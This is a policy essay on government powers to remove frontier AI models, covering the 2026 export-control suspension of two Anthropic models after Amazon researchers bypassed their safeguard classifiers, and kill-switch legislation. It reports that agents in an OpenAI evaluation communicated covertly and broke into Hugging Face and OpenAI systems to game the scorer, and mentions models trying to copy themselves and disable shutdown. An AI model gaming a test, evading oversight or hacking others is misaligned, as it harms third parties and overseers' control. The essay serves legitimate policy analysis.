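A developer could argue that a removal order violates the First Amendment because a language model produces text. Courts have not settled whether that text is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if the text is not protected speech, users have a right to receive information, and developers may have rights in how they design a model's answers.

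The free-speech objection is weak when the violation is an attack on a computer. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the reason for it was unrelated to them. In January 2025 the Court also upheld a law that threatened to shut down TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users. It relied on Congress's concern about China's access to those users' data.

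An order based on a model's output would be much harder to defend than one based on its actions. Judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before a court has ruled on it, and removing a whole model over one false statement about a politician would also block millions of lawful answers. Weapons advice falls in between, because it consists of words but can help someone kill people. Congress could reduce the legal risk by limiting emergency orders to systems' actions and dangerous technical help, and leaving defamation to ordinary lawsuits.

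### Customers who depend on the system

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Southwest Airlines lost the use of 34 aircraft from a fleet of about 750. A hospital or software company that has built its work around one AI model could lose a much larger share of its operations. Other models may be available, but they behave differently, so the customer would have to retest its products before switching.

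The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary ways to limit this damage. An order must include a timetable for compliance, and it could exempt hospitals or let existing customers keep using the system with fewer tools. But the bill does not require the Secretary to consider customers, and only the developer has a right to a hearing. A better rule would require the Secretary to publish an estimate of the harm to customers and hear from them before renewing an order.

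Regulators could also prepare for a removal by requiring developers of widely used models to keep an earlier version ready, and hospitals to have a fallback that does not depend on the same model. Califano's 90 days let doctors move their patients to other treatments. A model that is attacking computers cannot stay online that long, but one whose fault appears only in rare circumstances might be allowed to with restrictions.

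### Political misuse

A president could use removal orders to punish a company he dislikes, or threaten a company with removal to win concessions. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label in court in June, according to Tom's Hardware.

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. The Secretary would have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days and publish final orders with reasons. Any other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8, and a developer could sue to stop anyone who tried to do so another way. If Lieu's bill also passed, the Department of Homeland Security could use its shutdown power for such a risk only if the bill expressly referred to section 8.

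The protections have gaps. The bill does not require publication of provisional orders, so a company could be under one for weeks without the public knowing. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods for making one, so an administration that wants fewer constraints has a reason not to publish any. The rule against other restrictions covers only those that officials impose because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who called a developer disloyal or a supply-chain risk could still act under other laws.

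A friendly administration could also protect a company by declining to act against its model. Nobody could make the Secretary issue an order, even after a private assessor had referred an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could require the Secretary to publish an explanation whenever he or she rejected a referral. It could also require CAISI to give its technical opinion before a final order, so that an official who ignored the evidence, whether to remove a model or to protect it, would have to do so openly. No such rules were in force in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went off the market.

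## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce forced two of the most capable AI models off the market for about two and a half weeks. It lacked the kind of removal power Russell proposed, so it used export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those controls on a particular frontier model.

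### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that might help a hacker.

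Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then got around some of these safeguards and obtained information about software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about this, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). The government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, states that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company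 had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. These accounts are largely compatible if the first warning and the order came on the same day, Friday 12 June.

At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, whether in Beijing, London or Anthropic's own offices. The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both. But it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

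### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic, Sacks and unnamed officials made the connection with Amazon's findings public. Sacks thought the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable. A senior official instead blamed the company's response to the government's concerns and a resulting loss of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

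Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, said the company had seen the method reveal only a few minor flaws, all already known, and had received only verbal evidence from officials. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

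Those tests are good evidence that the demonstration did not justify restricting Fable 5, since an attacker could have obtained the same help elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker might have obtained with the same method. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, though it had some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and saw only questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

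The government made no technical evidence public during the suspension. According to The Executive Brief, a White House official told reporters that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The agency may well have known something it could not publish, but nobody outside the government could check this.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers and government officials met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before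 Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because the government had approved its users.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic from his final letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell officials about malicious activity. Separately, the company promised the government more access to new models before release, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

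The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. The order could still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have one dangerous gap, but the department has not explained how it weighed the safeguards' overall strength against the risk of such a gap.

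Part of the disagreement arose because the industry had no agreed way to grade a bypass. Anthropic has since begun drafting a grading standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher, but a shared standard would have required him to explain why.

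### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law covers technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also tell a company by private letter that certain transactions now need a licence. It has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

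Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

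Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the main difficulty, which is that only questions and answers cross the border when a foreigner uses a hosted model. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which suggests that many members thought the department did not yet have this power.

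Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless finds the authority plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that the definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might itself qualify if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. The government could also argue that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because foreign companies can train a rival model on a large number of its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives reasons to doubt both arguments. Lutnick's order covered whole models and named no controlled item that their answers might help to build. The regulations also do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code.

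The order's breadth is even harder to defend. The military intelligence regulation covers named countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. An order covering only the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would not have affected ordinary customers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

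Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the United States on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the export-control statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never decide whether they were lawful.

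### Notice, reasons and review

Anthropic had a few hours' notice at most and received no written account of the facts to which it could respond. The order was to last until further notice, and violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could apply for licences, but the department had published no standard for granting them to users of an AI model.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) explains that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but need not approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler insisted that the decision was based on a risk evaluation and not on "a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

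Four House members, two from each party, had raised many of these issues on 18 June. Their letter to Lutnick, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions. They asked whether the department had followed the statute's process for identifying emerging technologies, including public notice. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade him to lift the order. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, have since worked on rival bills that include emergency powers over AI.

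Courts offer limited help in such a case. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the provisions that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the court would not review the evidence as it ordinarily would.

### How the suspension compares with Russell's proposal

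The department had no published list of prohibited behaviours and no rule specifying how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. The episode concerned what people might do with Fable 5, so a ban on AI systems breaking into computers would not have covered it. Mythos 5's actions against real targets in AISI's July test were much closer to the behaviour Russell wanted to forbid.

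Anthropic also had no legal duty to demonstrate compliance before release, although it had let American and British officials test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but an official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause it. If a formal decision had been on file, everyone would have known which account was right, and Lutnick would have had to explain what had changed in three days.

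Lutnick acted on a prediction that foreign intelligence services might obtain the models, and his letter did not accuse Anthropic of violating any rule. The company had no hearing beforehand. It had a chance to argue its case in later meetings with officials, but these were private and both models were already offline.

The conditions for return also came out of those meetings. In a statement quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the president's order of 2 June had created no approval requirement. On a strict reading of Russell's rule, Fable 5 would still be off the market, because a classifier that stops one method in more than 99 percent of attempts does not prove that the problem cannot recur.

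### Fast removal without rules

The suspension is evidence that the government can take a frontier model off the market quickly. Both models went offline within hours of a letter, including one that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic complied even though it thought the decision was wrong, and then built a fix in less than three weeks. Other companies noticed, and later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

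The suspension was technically easy because a single company controlled every copy that customers could use. But the order, which was meant for foreigners, also cut off every American user. Legion said each day without Fable 5 disrupted its business. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had already been using the model, and a former French prime minister warned that infrastructure controlled by others can be unplugged. Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to search their software for tools that might call on the models indirectly. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which limited the damage, but security teams lost a stronger tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

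Critics see the same events as a warning. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no clear reason why it had singled out Anthropic. This evidence falls well short of proving retaliation. OpenAI also faced restrictions, though by request rather than by order, and an administration that wanted to ruin Anthropic would be unlikely to have lifted the controls in under three weeks. But the government has not published its reasons, so nobody outside it can rule out retaliation.

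Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's success in getting past even the best-defended systems supports the claim. A usable rule would have to specify how serious a weakness must be before the regulator removes a model from the market.

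The department could have acted just as quickly with better rules. An emergency order can take effect at once and still give reasons, with a hearing to follow, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Kessler expects more rules on releases, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

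## Systems that a market ban does not reach

Anthropic could take Fable 5 off the market within hours because it controlled every copy that customers used. A regulator would often have less control, because people may already have downloaded a model, a foreign company may supply it, or its developer may use it only in-house. The best-documented break-in by AI agents in 2026 came mainly from a model that OpenAI had never sold.

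### What an order can stop

An order stops a hosted model almost at once, along with every product that sends requests to it. Some customers buy access through another company's cloud service, so the order has to bind that company as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would also apply to anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer.

Products that contain their own copy of a model keep running. A carmaker might build a small model into its dashboards, or a bank might run a licensed copy on its own servers. To stop these copies, the regulator would need a recall, in which owners delete the file or install a replacement.

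People who have already downloaded a model's weights can also keep running and sharing them after a ban. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers only. Somebody posted them online about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain, compress or merge them with another model's, and an order that named only the original would not cover the result. It also would not cover a derived model, which a developer trains on the original's answers and which may share none of its weights.

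A foreign company can serve American users from computers abroad. It will probably obey an American order if it has customers or assets in the United States to protect. Otherwise, officials can act only against the American firms that help it reach users, such as app stores and hosting companies.

An order that only ends sales lets a developer keep testing the model in-house, training it and using it to write software.

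### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

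The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 percent came from those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept a false solution. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for answers online. The attack was pointless, because most of the agents already had the answer the scorer wanted. They expected the scorer to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but it went ahead.

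The agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. Between 13 and 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of his work with METR, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to selected partners in June.

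METR's figures are good estimates but not a full count. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Their data were missing a small part of the activity, and they did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### What a rule against hacking would have changed

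The draft rule against breaking into computers would have forbidden the attack, but a market removal order would have achieved little because the model behind most of the attack had no customers. A strict regulator could have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part, but its customers would have lost a product while OpenAI could still have used the main model. OpenAI could also have objected that it had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test and that the customers' version still had them.

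A pre-market duty would not have covered the main model either, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Such a duty might lead to more incidents of this kind. A developer that must show a model will not attack other computers can hardly avoid testing how well it can attack them, and the agents escaped during such a test. A law that requires dangerous tests therefore needs rules for running them, such as separate networks, strict limits on internet access and staff who can stop a run at any hour.

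A duty to report escapes would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. An agent first gained unauthorised internet access during training on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. If the law had required OpenAI to report the first escape and pause until it understood the cause, the company might have closed the gap before July. But the duty would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they had seen and told the right people, which they did not manage in May.

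Hugging Face could also seek compensation under two proposed laws, which would apply whether or not a model is for sale. Crowell & Moring report that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents. A lawsuit comes too late to stop an attack, but the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to supervise its tests.

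The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged also happened during tests. AISI's July exercise is different because selected customers already had Mythos 5, the model that took most of the out-of-bounds actions, so a removal order could have taken it off the market.

### Rules for internal use

The FRONTIER Act would also cover models that are not on the market. It defines a developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a developer's duties can begin before it has anything to sell. An emergency order could suspend a model's development as well as its internal use. Developers would have to state in incident reports whether the incident involved internal use, and explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally.

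The bill might still have done little about the Hugging Face attack. It allows an emergency order only when a catastrophe is imminent, and it would normally require reports on internal use every three months. An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, and the attack began 60 days later, so both events could have fallen between two reports. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents would have applied in May if the first escape counted as "loss of control", a term the bill does not define.

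AI companies can reasonably object that government supervision of research would slow experiments and put trade secrets at risk. Biology has a precedent for such supervision. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the federal government, accept inspections and promptly report any theft, loss or release, even if they never sell anything. Complying takes time and money, but researchers still work with the germs.

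A simpler rule would require developers to monitor their internal agents at least as closely as those they sell. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, but if it is right, customers had a protection that the company's research lacked. Testers need to switch off filters that make a model refuse to hack to measure what it can do, but they can leave on a monitor that only watches for agents leaving the test.

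### Off-switches

The termination obligation that Russell proposed would require an off-switch to reach a system's copies and any other active programs it had created.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower version on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system offered through a hosted service or programming interface, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would need the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop a system from answering, or shut it down completely.

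The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps only after one of four kinds of incident: interference with a shutdown, a system hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records as evidence for investigators.

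TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, yet the bill might not have covered it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents involved were taking part in an evaluation. Officials could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The main model might also fall outside the bill because OpenAI had never offered it to anybody or earned money from it. Congress could fix both problems by counting any incident that affects someone else's computers, whether or not the model is on sale.

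An off-switch is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. At OpenAI, noticing the attack was a larger problem than the model resisting shutdown. The company began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, because a security alert had led it to investigate. The usual objection to an off-switch is that a capable model may resist it, and Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

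The objection still matters for the design of the switch. By 19 July the agents had full control of a research cluster, and a switch that depended on software in that cluster might have failed. Developers should put the switch on separate equipment, with passwords that no model can reach, and test it regularly. Copies are harder to stop. The agents had also run programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help to shut those down. The Kill Switch Act does not mention copies.

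One supporter of a shutdown switch, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law now guarantees that a company can shut down its own system. Closing that gap is fairly cheap for hosted models, though supporters do not claim that a switch would solve everything.

### Modified and derived models

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would automatically cover any model made by changing the suspended model's weights. It would also cover a later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Otherwise, a developer could make a small change to the model, rename it and put it back on sale.

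Correcting a fault usually means changing the model's weights, and the corrected version would stay suspended until the Secretary lifted the order or exempted it. The Secretary would have to answer a request within 14 days. This may seem unfair to a developer that has corrected the fault, but a short wait is reasonable when nobody outside the company has tested the correction.

The rule on derived models will be harder to enforce. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer may unknowingly train on another model's answers. The phrase "in substantial part" should exclude most such accidents, but officials would need training records to prove deliberate copying. The rule also applies automatically only to models developed after the order arrives, so the Secretary would have to name any earlier ones separately.

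A larger gap is that an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights last year and retrains them independently does not seem to belong to any of these groups. The Secretary might not be able to issue a separate order against that person, because the bill allows orders only against companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. Congress could extend orders to anyone who offers a suspended model to the public. Pursuing everyone who has the file on a home computer would be neither practical nor very useful.

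### Controls on open-weight release

Because nobody can recall published weights, the best time to act is before publication. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer publishes the weights of a model it had previously only hosted, but the developer would not need permission to publish them.

A stricter law could require developers to host a new model for several months before publishing its weights. If the model broke into a computer during that time, the regulator could still withdraw every copy. Small developers and researchers would have to wait for a model they could study and adapt freely, and a company without the money to host a model might never publish one. The law could avoid most of this harm by applying only to models that show serious hacking ability in tests.

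In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency studied open-weight models and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The break-ins of 2026 strengthen the case for acting, although the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not open-weight.

A ban on one hosted model would keep its abilities out of circulation only until open models caught up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its November 2024 study found gaps of 5 to 22 months on particular tests. The gap may have changed since these estimates, and it may be wider for hacking than for general ability. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that other companies' models, including open ones, would "soon" match the abilities its own agents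 had shown.

If open models trail hosted ones by *L* months, banning a hosted model that has been on sale for *t* months keeps its abilities out of circulation for about *L* − *t* months. For a model banned after one month on sale, that is about two months if the gap is three months, and eleven if the gap is a year. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last about four and a half months before the Secretary had to renew it, so with a three-month gap, open models would catch up within that time. If a rival company already sells an equally capable model, the ban does not take those abilities out of circulation.

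Two months could still give software companies time to repair the flaws that a model had found. An equally capable model may also behave better than the banned one. OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Sol accounted for only a small share of the activity at Hugging Face. OpenAI may have run fewer Sol agents, but AISI also found large differences in how leading models behave. Banning a system that breaks into computers can therefore do some good even if other systems have the same abilities.

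### Models from abroad

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered one of them, DeepSeek, to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But people in Italy could still download the model's weights from other websites and run it themselves.

American officials would have more influence, since Apple, Google and many of the largest hosting companies are American. The law against TikTok worked by threatening app stores and hosting companies with fines. A similar rule could keep a prohibited foreign model out of most ordinary products. It would do little to stop a determined user, and American firms would complain that they had lost a tool their foreign competitors could still use.

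Those competitors could also face fewer attacks if other governments enforced the same rules. Russell thinks an agreement to do this is possible because every country has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and he points to earlier agreements on nuclear safety and ozone-damaging chemicals. Compliance with those agreements was easier to check because a reactor or a chemical plant is much harder to hide than a computer file.

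### Chips that refuse unsafe software

Russell proposes dealing with copies by controlling the hardware. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could require those chips to check each piece of software before running it. At first, a chip might check only for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, it would require a proof that the software is safe.

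The second idea rests on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The owner of a computer sets a safety policy, for example that a program may not read memory outside its own area. The programmer supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker on the owner's computer confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof applies to this program. If someone changes the program in a way that makes it unsafe, the check fails.

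Proofs suit simple properties such as memory use. For a language model, a proof might cover the program that runs the weights, but not yet the behaviour the weights produce. Signature checks could come sooner, but a signature only identifies who produced a model. OpenAI could have signed its own internal model, and the chips would have run it.

Signatures would still be the only remedy that could stop people from running copies they had already downloaded. Chips that regularly received a list of withdrawn models could refuse to run them. To stop users from getting around the list with a slightly altered copy, the chips would also have to refuse every unsigned model. A hospital that adapted a model to its own records would then need an authorised producer to sign the new version, and whoever authorised the producers would have great power over what people could run. Russell prefers proofs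 partly because they would make such licensing unnecessary.

Older chips would still run any software, and Russell himself calls the change "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". A government could start with the chips in large data centres, because the biggest models need them and owners replace them every few years. That would still not cover smaller models on ordinary computers, including any that had learned to break into other people's systems.

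## Whether the duty would produce research on control

In July 2023 Russell told the Senate that his rules would "ensure that developers carry out further research" on making AI predictable and controllable, which he called "an important side-effect" in his December statement. "Ensure" is too strong, because a company facing a ban on hacking by its models can study how to control them, but it can also put a filter in front of them, train them to pass the regulator's tests, or restrict them to its own staff. Which option it chooses will depend on what each one costs and whether the regulator can tell them apart.

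### Safety afterwards and safety by design

Developers now train a model first and correct its behaviour later, with filters, monitors and further training. They use people's rankings of its answers and may also have the model criticise its own answers against written principles, which Anthropic calls constitutional AI. Russell describes such training as improving safety "after the fact", and the World Economic Forum article expresses doubt that such corrections will be enough as systems become more autonomous.

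Under safety by design, engineers would choose a type of system whose behaviour they could predict. Russell's *AI Regulation*, the text of his opening statement to the senators, compares this with the predictability people expect of an aircraft's autopilot. He expected developers to say that preventing the forbidden behaviours in language models was too hard, and answered, "This is no excuse."

In his written testimony, Russell names four directions for research on systems that are safe by design. The first is to build systems that learn what people want, including through "assistance games", in which a machine does not know a person's goals and treats what the person does as evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people correct it. The second is to confine a system to steps of reasoning that mathematicians have proved sound, so that it cannot deceive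 people or give wrong answers. The third, "well-founded AI", would build systems from parts with precise meanings, so that engineers could derive the behaviour of the whole from the parts. The fourth is formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, which Russell thinks has far too little contact with AI research.

The contrast is not clear-cut, because Russell lists human rankings and constitutional AI among the ways of learning people's preferences, even though he dismisses them as porous repairs in the same testimony. They are the only items on his list that frontier developers use on a large scale. The rest would probably require a different kind of system, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on language models has little desire to start again. A rule could therefore produce a lot of research, but not the kind Russell most wants.

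### The incentive in a simple model

Suppose a developer can spend *C* on control research before it releases a model. The research lowers the probability of a serious violation from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If a violation happens, the regulator detects it and traces it to the model with probability *d*, and removal then costs the developer *L* in lost profit and fines. Under market removal alone, the research pays if

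(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Under a pre-market duty, the developer earns the profit from release, *R*, only if the model passes. If the research raises the probability of passing from *q*₀ to *q*₁, it pays if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *R* > *C*.

This second condition does not depend on the chance of detection, because a developer that fails the test loses the profit even if nobody would have caught the model misbehaving.

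The following numbers are invented. Research costs $400 million and cuts the probability of a violation from 20 to 5 percent. The regulator detects half of all violations, and removal costs $2 billion. Release is worth $5 billion, and the research raises the chance of passing from 30 to 80 percent. The table starts from this case and varies some of the numbers.

| Invented case | Gain from research under removal alone | Gain from research under the duty alone | Does the research pay? |
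|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $150 million | $2.5 billion | Only under the duty |
| Regulator detects 90 percent of violations; removal costs $4 billion | $540 million | $2.5 billion | Under both |
| The same strong enforcement, but an easy test: research raises the chance of passing from 95 to 97 percent | $540 million | $100 million | Only under removal |
| Starting case, but a nearly impossible test: research raises the chance of passing from 0 to 1 percent | $150 million | $50 million | Under neither |
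| Start-up whose release is worth $200 million and whose loss from removal is $80 million | $6 million | $100 million | Under neither |

In the starting case, the gain under removal would rise to only $300 million even if the regulator caught every violation. If it caught half of them, removal would have to cost more than $5.3 billion to make the research worthwhile. The whole release is worth less than that, so only a very large fine could impose a loss that large.

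An easy test reverses the result, because a developer that will almost certainly pass has no reason to pay for research. Russell's scheme combines the two rules, so the threat of removal could still persuade that developer if the regulator kept looking for violations after approving the model. A nearly impossible test also fails to produce research, which is a problem for Russell's scheme because no developer of a frontier model can meet its demand for proof. A company might invest anyway if it expected the results to help with later models, but it might also give up on the American market.

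The model leaves out competition, which may be the best reason for a duty. Under removal alone, a developer that delays a release to do research can lose customers to one that does not. Under a duty, both must pass the same test, and the first to do so may have the market to itself for a while. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes a related argument for an industry-wide mechanism for pacing development that outsiders could verify.

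### What economists add

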